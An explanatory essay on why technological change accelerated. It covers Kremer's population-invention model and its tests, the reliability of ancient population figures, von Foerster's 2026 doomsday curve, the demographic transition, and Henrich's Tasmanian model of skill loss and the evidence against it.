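# Why technological change accelerated: population, communication, recorded memory, surplus and natural selection

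## What has accelerated, and how it is measured

Accelerating technological change is the tendency, over the long run of human history, for improvements in tools, techniques and knowledge to arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Makers of stone hand axes kept to much the same design for more than a million years. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and steam power in the eighteenth century. The progress that accelerated is cumulative, meaning that each generation keeps what it inherited and adds to it. Economists, anthropologists and archaeologists have proposed several causes. They need a way to measure the pace of change, as do people who use this history to forecast a technological singularity, a predicted point at which technology changes so fast that past trends stop being a guide.

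### Why population stands in for technology

Technology is hard to measure because, as Jones (2022) remarks in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, ideas are not directly observable in comparable units. A patent count, for example, gives a trivial gadget the same weight as the transistor. Economists therefore usually infer technology from what people produce with it.

Output is also a flawed measure. Statisticians value past production at recent prices, without adjusting for the goods that people could not yet buy. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, imagines receiving a present-day income but being allowed to buy nothing invented after 1800. Most people would feel much poorer, but their income as measured by the standard method would be unchanged.

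Hardly any output statistics exist from before about 1800, so researchers use population growth to measure technological change. They justify this with the idea of a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, in which better technology soon increases the population and leaves income per person about where it was. Kremer (1993) formalizes this in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A·P^(α−1). If families raise more surviving children when income is above some level and fewer when it is below, population settles where income per person equals that level, which makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology eventually multiplies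 the population by eight and leaves income per person unchanged. On these assumptions, population grows three times as fast as technology, and the two growth rates rise and fall together.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialization and found that those with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations but not higher incomes. Collins, in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, points out that flat living standards could therefore hide a good deal of technical progress.

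Population may track technology over millennia, but it is a poor guide to any one century. In England, plague drove both population and wages up and down for centuries. After allowing for this, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, found no productivity growth before 1600, then about 2% per decade until 1800. They also found that population affected wages so weakly that wages stayed away from the level they were supposed to return to for long periods. After 1800 population no longer tracks technology, because of the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that has accompanied rising incomes since the nineteenth century.

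Kremer assembled the population series that most later work uses. Four of its entries give the outline.

| Date | World population | Annual growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | about 15,400 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | about 1,240 years |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% | about 155 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | about 34 years |

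Each rate is the average from that date to the next entry in the full series. The rate rises about 450-fold from the first row to the last, but not steadily. Kremer's figures show faster growth in the centuries after 1000 BC (0.14%) than after AD 1, no growth between AD 200 and 400, and a fall in population in the century of the Black Death.

### From population to gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. De Long estimated it back to one million BC by multiplying Kremer's population figures by a guess at income per person. For the period since 1820, he took incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier dates, he inferred income from the rate of population growth. He based this on the period from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when world population grew faster as the world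 grew richer, and an extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person.

De Long also adjusted for new goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by a further four, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. The resulting series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $0.37 billion in 10,000 BC to $18.5 billion in AD 1, $129 billion in 1750 and $41 trillion in 2000. He also published a version without the new-goods adjustment and another that holds income per person constant before 1500. Leaving out the adjustment raises every figure before 1800 by the same factor of about 3.7, so the adjustment makes growth after 1800 steeper but does not change growth rates before then.

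The preferred series contains no independent evidence about incomes before 1820, because it is calculated from Kremer's population series using a formula. If the two series agree about the shape of ancient growth, they count as only one piece of evidence.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 2% a year reaches 200 after about 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. The quantity eventually becomes very large, but it is still finite at any given date.

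In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. Suppose a quantity again starts at 100 and grows at 2% a year, but the rate is now proportional to the quantity, so it reaches 4% at 200 and 8% at 400. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years, and the formula reaches infinity after that finite time.

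David Roodman, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, writes both cases as a single rule: growth rate = s·y^B, where y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant. B = 0 gives exponential growth, and B = 1 gives the example above. If B is anything above 0, y reaches infinity in a finite time. From the same starting point, this takes 100 years when B is one-half, compared with 50 when B is 1. Roodman complains that in much of the debate people test whether B equals 1, when it is more important to know whether B exceeds 0.

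In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, all engineers, fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Population soon left the curve, because the formula required its growth rate to keep rising and the rate has fallen since the 1960s. A hyperbolic formula can describe a stretch of the past well, but it must break down before its final date because nothing physical becomes infinite.

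### Ideas and the idea equation

Growth can speed up as population rises because ideas, unlike fields and most other resources, do not have to be divided among more people. They are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, an account of the economist who built a theory of growth on this property, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Dissolving salts and a little sugar in water, in the right proportions, saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate supply of the ingredients, but the recipe only has to be discovered once. Similarly, a firm that opens a second computer factory needs another building and workforce but does not have to invent the computer again. The cost of finding an idea is the same whether ten people use it or ten million. Income per person can therefore depend on the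 total stock of ideas rather than on the number of ideas per person.

Economists describe the production of ideas with what may be called the idea equation:

dA/dt = g·N^λ·A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves in a year.
- N is the number of minds at work. In the simplest models this is the whole population; in models of modern economies it is the number of researchers.
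- g is the productivity of those minds, which covers everything from talent to institutions.
- λ, the returns to more minds, governs how much faster ideas arrive when more people look for them. At λ = 1 twice the people make twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. A value above 1 is possible if people in large groups specialize and stimulate each other.
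- φ, the returns to existing knowledge, governs how far past discoveries make new ones easier (φ above 0) or harder (φ below 0).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g·N^λ·A^(φ−1), and shows why φ = 1 matters. If φ = 0.5 and the number of minds is fixed, then by the time technology has quadrupled, past discoveries have doubled the yearly improvement, but the percentage growth rate has halved. Only a rise in N or g can then keep growth exponential. At φ = 1 a fixed number of minds produces steady exponential growth, and above 1 growth accelerates even if N never changes. N may also depend on A, as it does in a Malthusian economy, and Kremer's model combines that dependence with this growth equation.

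Because technology has no natural unit, economists can assign different values of φ to the same history. If one measures technology by A and another by A², a φ of 0 on the first scale is 0.5 on the second. An estimate of φ therefore means little unless we know how its author measured A. But a φ of 1 stays at 1 under any such change, and values below 1 stay below it, so whether φ is below 1 is a more robust question than whether it is positive.

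### How good are the early figures?

Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their figures. For most countries before 1500, the figures are little more than guesswork, as McEvedy and Jones often admitted. They wrote that there was nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but still gave totals covering two thousand years. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900. More than a third of the countries in the atlas exactly double in population between the years 1 and 1000.

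The guesses also build in assumptions about economies and population growth. McEvedy and Jones often judged what sort of economy a region had and inferred from that how many people it could feed, so a researcher who uses their populations as a sign of economic development is partly relying on their opinions of it. They defended their world total for AD 1, the second row of the table above, by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. The atlas can mislead even where good records exist. It shows the population of England and Wales growing 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield's reconstruction from births and deaths shows a slight fall.

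Other datasets provide less of a check than their number suggests. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) traced six of them and found that few, if any, are independent. The one Newberry rates highest is essentially the 1978 atlas with better modern figures. *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002) traces the consensus on the period after 1650 largely to one man, Walter Willcox, who was keen to show that European expansion had raised population worldwide. De Long had noticed how closely the estimates matched and rightly concluded that this does not make them correct.

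Kremer anticipated part of the objection, the charge that the data are biased towards his theory. He replied that McEvedy and Jones seem to have thought population rose after a great invention and then levelled off, which is not his theory, and that any points they filled in along an exponential curve would count against his own. This is a fair reply, but it does not address the other problem, that a number chosen to fit a curve provides no evidence about that curve.

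Population growth rates rose by orders of magnitude, and this conclusion barely depends on the disputed figures. At the AD 1 growth rate in the table, population doubles every 1,240 years. Projected backwards at that rate, a population of 170 million shrinks to two people in about 33,000 years, whereas fossils of *Homo sapiens* go back some 300,000 years. Starting from 400 million adds only another 1,500 years. Average growth over most of the species' existence must therefore have been far slower than in Roman times, and modern censuses leave no doubt that growth in the 1960s, at nearly 2% a year, was far faster.

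The finer shape of the curve is less certain. The U.S. Census Bureau lists rival population estimates: 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC, 170 to 400 million in AD 1, and 629 to 961 million in 1750. Depending on which ends of the ranges one picks, average growth was between 0.03% and 0.06% a year over the ten millennia before AD 1, and between 0.03% and 0.10% from then to 1750, so it may have tripled or not changed. From 1750 to 1950 it was between 0.46% and 0.70%, well above both earlier ranges. The estimates therefore support a modern acceleration, but they don't establish the steady build-up to it that a hyperbola requires. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, adds that Kremer's figures between 10,000 and 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. These numbers are too imprecise to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few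 separate exponential periods, or to determine B to a decimal place.

### Five proposed causes

Most explanations of the acceleration belong to one of five families, each of which works through one or more terms of the idea equation. A larger population contains more potential inventors, which raises N. Communication lets people combine what they know and avoid repeating each other's work, so the same N produces more ideas. Recorded memory, which is information stored outside the brain in a readable form such as a tablet, book or file, preserves A when its holders die and lets strangers use it. Surplus, the output beyond what producers need to live and replace themselves, frees some people to invent, which raises the number of inventors even if the population stays the same. Natural selection on human genes may have changed people's abilities or temperaments in ways that raised g.

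Natural selection is easy to confuse with the selection of ideas, in which people copy the fish hook that catches more fish and stop making the other one. A technique can pass between unrelated adults in an afternoon and cross a continent in a lifetime, whereas genes pass only from parents to children. Under the simplest model, a gene variant whose carriers leave 5% more surviving children needs over ninety generations, or more than two thousand years, to spread from 1% of the population to 50%. From here on, "natural selection" means only this slower process, a change in the frequency of human genes through differences in survival and reproduction.

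## How population growth and invention feed each other

Of the five proposed causes, population has the most explicit theory, which combines two older claims. Malthus held that better technology lets the land feed more people. Simon Kuznets, in 1960, and Julian Simon, in 1977, argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. If both claims are true, more people produce more inventions, which let the land feed still more people, who invent even faster. Ronald Lee modeled such a loop in 1988. Most later writers start from Kremer's 1993 version, a short model that he tested on a million years of population estimates.

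### The model step by step

In a Malthusian economy, population settles where income per person reaches a fixed level. Output is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology and P is population. If α is two-thirds, doubling the population with the same technology raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once, so it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast when α is two-thirds.

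The remaining assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of a useful idea however many other people there are, so twice the people have twice the ideas. Each idea also improves technology by a certain percentage, rather than by a fixed amount. In the idea equation this means that N is the whole population and that λ and φ both equal 1:

growth rate of technology = g·P

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so:

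growth rate of population = g·P/(1−α)

Since g and α are constants, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. A world of 200 million people grows at twice the percentage rate of a world of 100 million, and adds four times as many people each year. If technology instead improved at a constant rate, population would grow exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. The two theories therefore predict different patterns in the historical record.

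The relevant population in the model is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach one another, either the whole world or a region with no outside contact. The model therefore does not imply that populous countries should be richer than small ones. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), as Kremer points out, but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere.

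### If ideas get harder to find

The loop can work without λ and φ both being 1. With the full idea equation, technology grows at the rate g·P^λ·A^(φ−1). Because population keeps pace with technology, A is proportional to P^(1−α). Substituting this for A gives the general result:

growth rate of population ∝ P^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

The exponent on P is the B of Roodman's rule, and growth is hyperbolic whenever the exponent is above zero. Extra minds raise it through λ. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which lowers the exponent. But with α at two-thirds, only a third of this effect counts, because doubling technology eventually multiplies the population by eight, providing many more inventors to work on the harder problems.

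If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, φ is 0 and the percentage gain from each one shrinks over time. With λ at 1, the exponent is still two-thirds. If duplicated effort lowers λ to 0.5, the exponent is one-sixth and growth still accelerates, though slowly. With λ at 1, acceleration stops only if φ falls to −2. Growth therefore accelerates under much weaker conditions in a Malthusian economy than in one with a fixed population, where φ must be above 1.

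Different pairs of λ and φ give the same exponent, so population history alone cannot determine either one. For example, the exponent is 1 when λ is 0 and φ is 4, in which case new technology depends only on existing technology and the number of people makes no difference. Kremer rejects this possibility because, at φ = 4, doubling technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. He estimates that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without its growth rate rising by anything close to that. He concludes from the modern record that φ is no higher than 1, which means that an exponent near 1 requires λ to be at least about 1.

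He then estimates φ and λ. If technology now grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, and the historical exponent was exactly 1, then φ is 0.4 and λ is 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that each person is more inventive in a larger population, which Kuznets thought likely because cities bring thinkers together and let them specialize. But the estimates are fragile, because they count everyone as an inventor in the modern period too. If the relevant N is the number of researchers, and that grows by 3% a year, the same two equations give a φ of −2 and a λ of 2.

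### The test against world population

Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and fitted a straight line relating the average population growth rate in each period to the population at its start. Each extra billion people went with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92).

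Multiplying the slope by the population in billions shows what it implies. The 2026 population and growth rate below are United Nations projections reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Date | Population | Growth rate from the line | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 0.63% | 0.40% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
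| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 4.3% | 0.83% |

The line is off by up to about 60% for the first three dates, which is fairly close given that the actual growth rate rose 36-fold between them. For 2026 it is five times too high. It predicts growth of 4.3% a year, which would add about 360 million people annually, but the world is adding about 69 million.

The result changes somewhat with the method. Kremer also ran the test with more weight on longer periods, because wars and epidemics average out over them. The slope barely changed, to 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62. Using only the 27 periods after 200 BC gave slopes of 0.537 without the weighting and 0.548 with it. When he used eleven periods of nearly equal length, ten of 200 years and one of 190, the slope doubled to 1.11, with an R² of 0.85. He expected this increase because population grew from 0.9 to 5.3 billion between 1800 and 1990, so the average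 growth rate over that period reflects far more people than were alive at its start. He also let the exponent vary instead of fixing it at 1, and got estimates between 0.91 and 1.43, which he advises treating with caution.

The R² of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the eight periods since 1900 largely determine the line. In the other 29 of the 37 periods, the world began with fewer than 1.4 billion people. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, left out everything after 1400 and found no strong relationship between population and its growth rate. When he fitted a curve to the data up to 1500, the projected population for 2000 was less than a billion.

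Kremer had anticipated the complaint that his result depends on the industrial era. In his weighted test, the relationship was statistically significant at every cut-off date after 4000 BC. By his calculations, population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Most of the increase came with farming. Birchenall's results fit this pattern, since he could not reject hyperbolic growth in the data up to 200 BC and found that growth then tended to slow until 1500. Even if the population figures are accurate, the premodern record is better evidence that growth sped up after farming began than that it stayed proportional to population.

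Something else may have driven both population and invention. Not every rising quantity fits the data. The calendar year, for instance, explains almost nothing, because the growth rate rose slowly for millennia and then very fast. But Kremer concedes that a quantity growing exponentially at the right rate could displace population from his equation, though he adds that few obvious economic variables grew that way. World population provides only one history, so a better test would compare several.

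### Regions cut off by rising seas

The end of the last ice age provided something close to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumes that all five began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre. The larger regions would then have had more people, and so more inventors, and should have had more advanced technology when Europeans restored contact after 1492.

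| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 |

In 1500, regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools, all of which Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

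Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. These odds are evidence against luck, but they do not show that population was the cause, because larger regions may have had other advantages. Eurasia, for example, had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Kremer also ranked the technologies by his own judgment, already knowing the outcome. In the two smallest cases, people may have lost technology rather than invented it slowly, since Tasmanians lost some skills their ancestors had.

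The model ranks the regions correctly by population density but doesn't predict the densities accurately. To produce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed a slope more than six times the one he found in the world population data. With this steeper slope, the model gives Australia 0.034 people per square kilometre, not far from the estimate of 0.026. But it gives the Americas only 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate. He suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and a starting population that was too low.

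Birchenall objects to the comparison and argues that sub-Saharan Africa is a fairer match for the Americas, because it also stretches from north to south, had few species suitable for farming, and was partly isolated, in its case by the Sahara. By his account, Africa had more people than the Americas and its population grew faster after farming began, but it had no large cities in 1500. Teotihuacan in Mexico had been among the world's ten largest cities in AD 400. He also infers from genetic diversity that most people lived in Africa before farming, although farming started later there than elsewhere.

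This is a problem for a theory in which only population size matters, but it doesn't clearly refute it. Cities are only one sign of technology, and sub-Saharan Africans smelted iron, which nobody in the Americas did. Birchenall acknowledges that genetic diversity depends on a population's age as well as its size. The comparison of the five regions makes it harder to believe that population had no effect on technology, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

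### Does crowding force people to invent?

The Danish economist Ester Boserup gave a different reason why a larger population might improve technology. In a 1965 book, she argued that people adopt new farming methods when population outgrows what the old methods can feed. She drew on examples from Southeast Asia and western Europe, where farmers had improved their techniques under this pressure. Lee's 1988 model uses her mechanism. Boserup's theory depends on the number of people relative to the available land, whereas Kremer's depends on the number of people who might come up with an idea.

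Kremer objects that if hardship drives invention, prosperity should weaken it. He argues that incomes and the pace of technological change have instead risen together over most of history. This objection is strong for the past two centuries but weaker for earlier times, when incomes stay flat in his own simple model. It is also compatible with a narrower version of Boserup's claim, that farmers who already know a more laborious method adopt it only when land runs short. That version would explain the spread of known techniques but not the origin of new ones.

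The isolated regions help distinguish the two theories. If they all started out equally crowded, Boserup's mechanism doesn't explain why the larger ones pulled ahead, but a theory based on the number of inventors does. However, nobody can check the starting densities.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Kremer's test follows an approach that three engineers at the University of Illinois had used 33 years before. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from biology. When fruit flies fill a milk bottle, they compete for food and their population stops growing. People can communicate, the engineers reasoned, and can therefore cooperate against nature instead of just competing with one another. A larger human population might then grow faster. They offered no theory of invention, and simply fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

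population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In 1960, with 66.87 years left, the curve gives a population of 2.8 billion, compared with a true figure of about 3.0 billion. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining. The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. The slopes also nearly match, since both the curve and his line give growth of about 1.6% a year at three billion people.

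The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the fit pointed to some time between 2021 and 2032. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

The paper contained other jokes. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They ran the curve backwards to a human population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, but "will be squeezed to death." But they seriously proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady by keeping the average family to just over two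 children.

As the date approached, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) called the estimate "dead wrong". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected to treating it as a failed forecast. He had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and recalls that its aim was to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed formula onto people who can change their behaviour. The call for a peoplo-stat supports this reading, since it makes sense only if people could still depart from the predicted growth curve.

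The formula did well for three decades. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population in 1994 was still above the formula's prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. The growth rate had fallen below the formula's rate earlier. In 1980 the formula implied growth of 2.1% a year and rising, but Kremer's figures show an average of only 1.8% over the following decade. Because the population had been higher than predicted, it took years of slower growth for the prediction to overtake it. After that the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, more than three times the true number. On November 13, 2026, about 8.3 billion people were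 alive.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

According to Cohen, the failure occurred because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once and making the population growth rate depend on income.

If α is two-thirds, population has to grow three times as fast as technology for income per person to stay level. When technology improved by 0.02% a year, population growth of 0.06% was enough. If technology improved by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 6%, doubling every twelve years, and people cannot raise children that fast, so income starts to rise. At first this speeds up population growth, because more children survive, but beyond some level of income, birth rates fall. Kremer lists several possible reasons: parents' time becomes more valuable,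 children need more schooling, families change how they support the old, and women's wages rise relative to men's.

World population followed this path. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) shows the growth rate rising in line with population to a peak of about 2.1% a year, at around three billion people, and then falling. More people may still produce more ideas, but better technology now makes people richer without increasing the population.

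If φ is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate λn/(1−φ). With Kremer's estimates of λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, technology would grow twice as fast as population, so population growth of 1% would sustain technological growth of 2%. If population stopped growing, technology would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. A rising share of people working in research could postpone this slowdown.

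The United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think that as of 2026 the world's birth rate is probably already too low to replace the population. They also find that birth rates have fallen mainly in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling. This fits poorly with Kremer's account, in which birth rates fall because incomes rise. Whatever the reason for the decline, the loop between population growth and invention stays broken as long as better technology doesn't lead to more births.

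## How large groups keep skills that small groups lose

In Kremer's model, each generation inherits all the technology of the one before, and population size affects only how fast people add to it. But before writing existed, a technique survived only if someone learned it from a person who already knew it, and learners make mistakes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that a group therefore needs a minimum number of learners to keep a difficult skill, and that in a smaller group the skill gets worse with each generation.

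### Copying the most skilled person

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines a population of N people who practise some skill, such as making fishing nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most do worse than she does, because they forget steps or misjudge which details matter. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the generation after that tries to copy the best of them.

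Two quantities describe how well people copy. The typical copying loss, α, is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among learners. The spread, β, measures how much the learners' results differ from one another. (This α has nothing to do with Kremer's, which is the exponent on population in his output formula.) Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. His equation follows from two properties of this curve:

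- The average result is 0.577β above the most common one, so the average learner falls short of the expert by α − 0.577β.
- The best of N people is, on average, β ln N above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Learners gain β ln N by copying the expert instead of an average person, and lose α − 0.577β in the copying. From one generation to the next, then:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

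Skill holds steady when this is zero, which gives the critical group size:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The group needs about 616 learners if α/β is 7 and about 1,674 if it is 8. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies this number by about 2.7, so a slightly harder skill needs a much larger group.

These numbers are large because few learners surpass the expert. At α/β = 7, about one attempt in 1,100 succeeds. A group of 616 has a 43% chance of producing at least one learner who surpasses the expert in any generation. This is just enough to maintain the skill, because gains are larger than losses, though less frequent.

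The table shows what happens to three skills when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800.

| α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.74β |

The two easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, while the hardest begins to decline. Taken literally, the equation implies that the decline never stops, but Henrich assumes that people eventually switch to a simpler technique they can maintain, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

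### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's simple technology. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, long before the rising sea cut it off. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any people known at the time. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including several kinds of net, sewn bark canoes and multipronged fishing spears.

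Some of this difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, and fish bones disappeared from sites across the island. Wear marks suggest people had used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians Europeans met wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and smeared themselves with grease. Their stone tools, however, had become slightly finer.

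Henrich argues that the sea reduced the number of people a Tasmanian could learn from. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He then excludes children and allows for men and women learning different skills, which leaves about 1,000 learners, or 800 without the elderly. A group of that size could maintain and even improve easy skills but would lose hard ones, which fits the finer stone tools and the missing bone tools.

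Henrich rejects the explanation that Tasmanians gave up tools they didn't need in their climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, hunted seals and birds on a colder coast, and they had bows, nets, harpoons and fitted clothing. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) points out that small populations can also lose a tool by accident, because fewer people know how to make it. Henrich argues that accidents would eliminate simple tools as well as complex ones, and that people would reinvent useful things within a few thousand years.

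Archaeologists dispute how much Tasmanians lost. Some think the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, though Henrich asks why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) lists bone points as the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and strung necklaces of pierced shells, all of which are harder.

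The objection is serious, though a bone point may be easy to make and still belong to a difficult craft. If people used the points for sewing, the skill they risked losing was tailoring. A larger weakness is that much of Henrich's list consists of things Tasmanians "lost, or never developed". If mainlanders invented a tool after the sea rose, its absence from Tasmania is evidence of slow invention, which Kremer's model already explains. Only things that Tasmanians once had and then lost support a theory of loss, and archaeologists agree on only one such case.

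*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) describes a case that seems to contradict the model. The Polar Inuit and the Angmagssalik Inuit of Greenland made complex implements although each group had only a few hundred people who could learn from one another. In the model, a group of 300 can maintain skills with α/β up to about 6.3, so the Inuit case fits if their tools were easier to copy than they look. Nobody has measured α and β for a harpoon, and unless researchers estimate them independently, almost any toolkit is compatible with the theory.

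*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) describes Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum piece. The learners' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β implied that the group could plausibly lose the technique again if its teachers weren't skilled enough.

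### Counting tools

A more general test is whether larger societies have more elaborate tools. Most researchers use a method devised by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, who counted the kinds of tool a people used to get food and the distinct parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited crab trap may have sixteen.

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd applied this method to the fishing tools of ten societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The effect is clear but far from proportional, since Hawaii had 250 times Malekula's population but only five to six times as many kinds of tool.

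Mark Collard and his colleagues got a different result in a 2005 study of twenty hunter-gatherer groups around the world. Population had no significant effect on the groups' toolkits, but the risk of failing to find food, which the researchers inferred from temperature and plant growth, did predict how the toolkits differed. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, a specialized tool is worth the trouble of making it. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, Collard's later study of hunter-gatherers in North America also supported risk as the explanation.

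Among farmers and herders, the pattern reversed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared forty groups on several continents. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts, while temperature and rainfall had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that population may matter only above some size, since many of the farming groups were much larger than the largest hunter-gatherer group, which had about 12,000 people. Henrich's equation doesn't predict this, because it gives extra learners the largest proportional effect just above the critical size.

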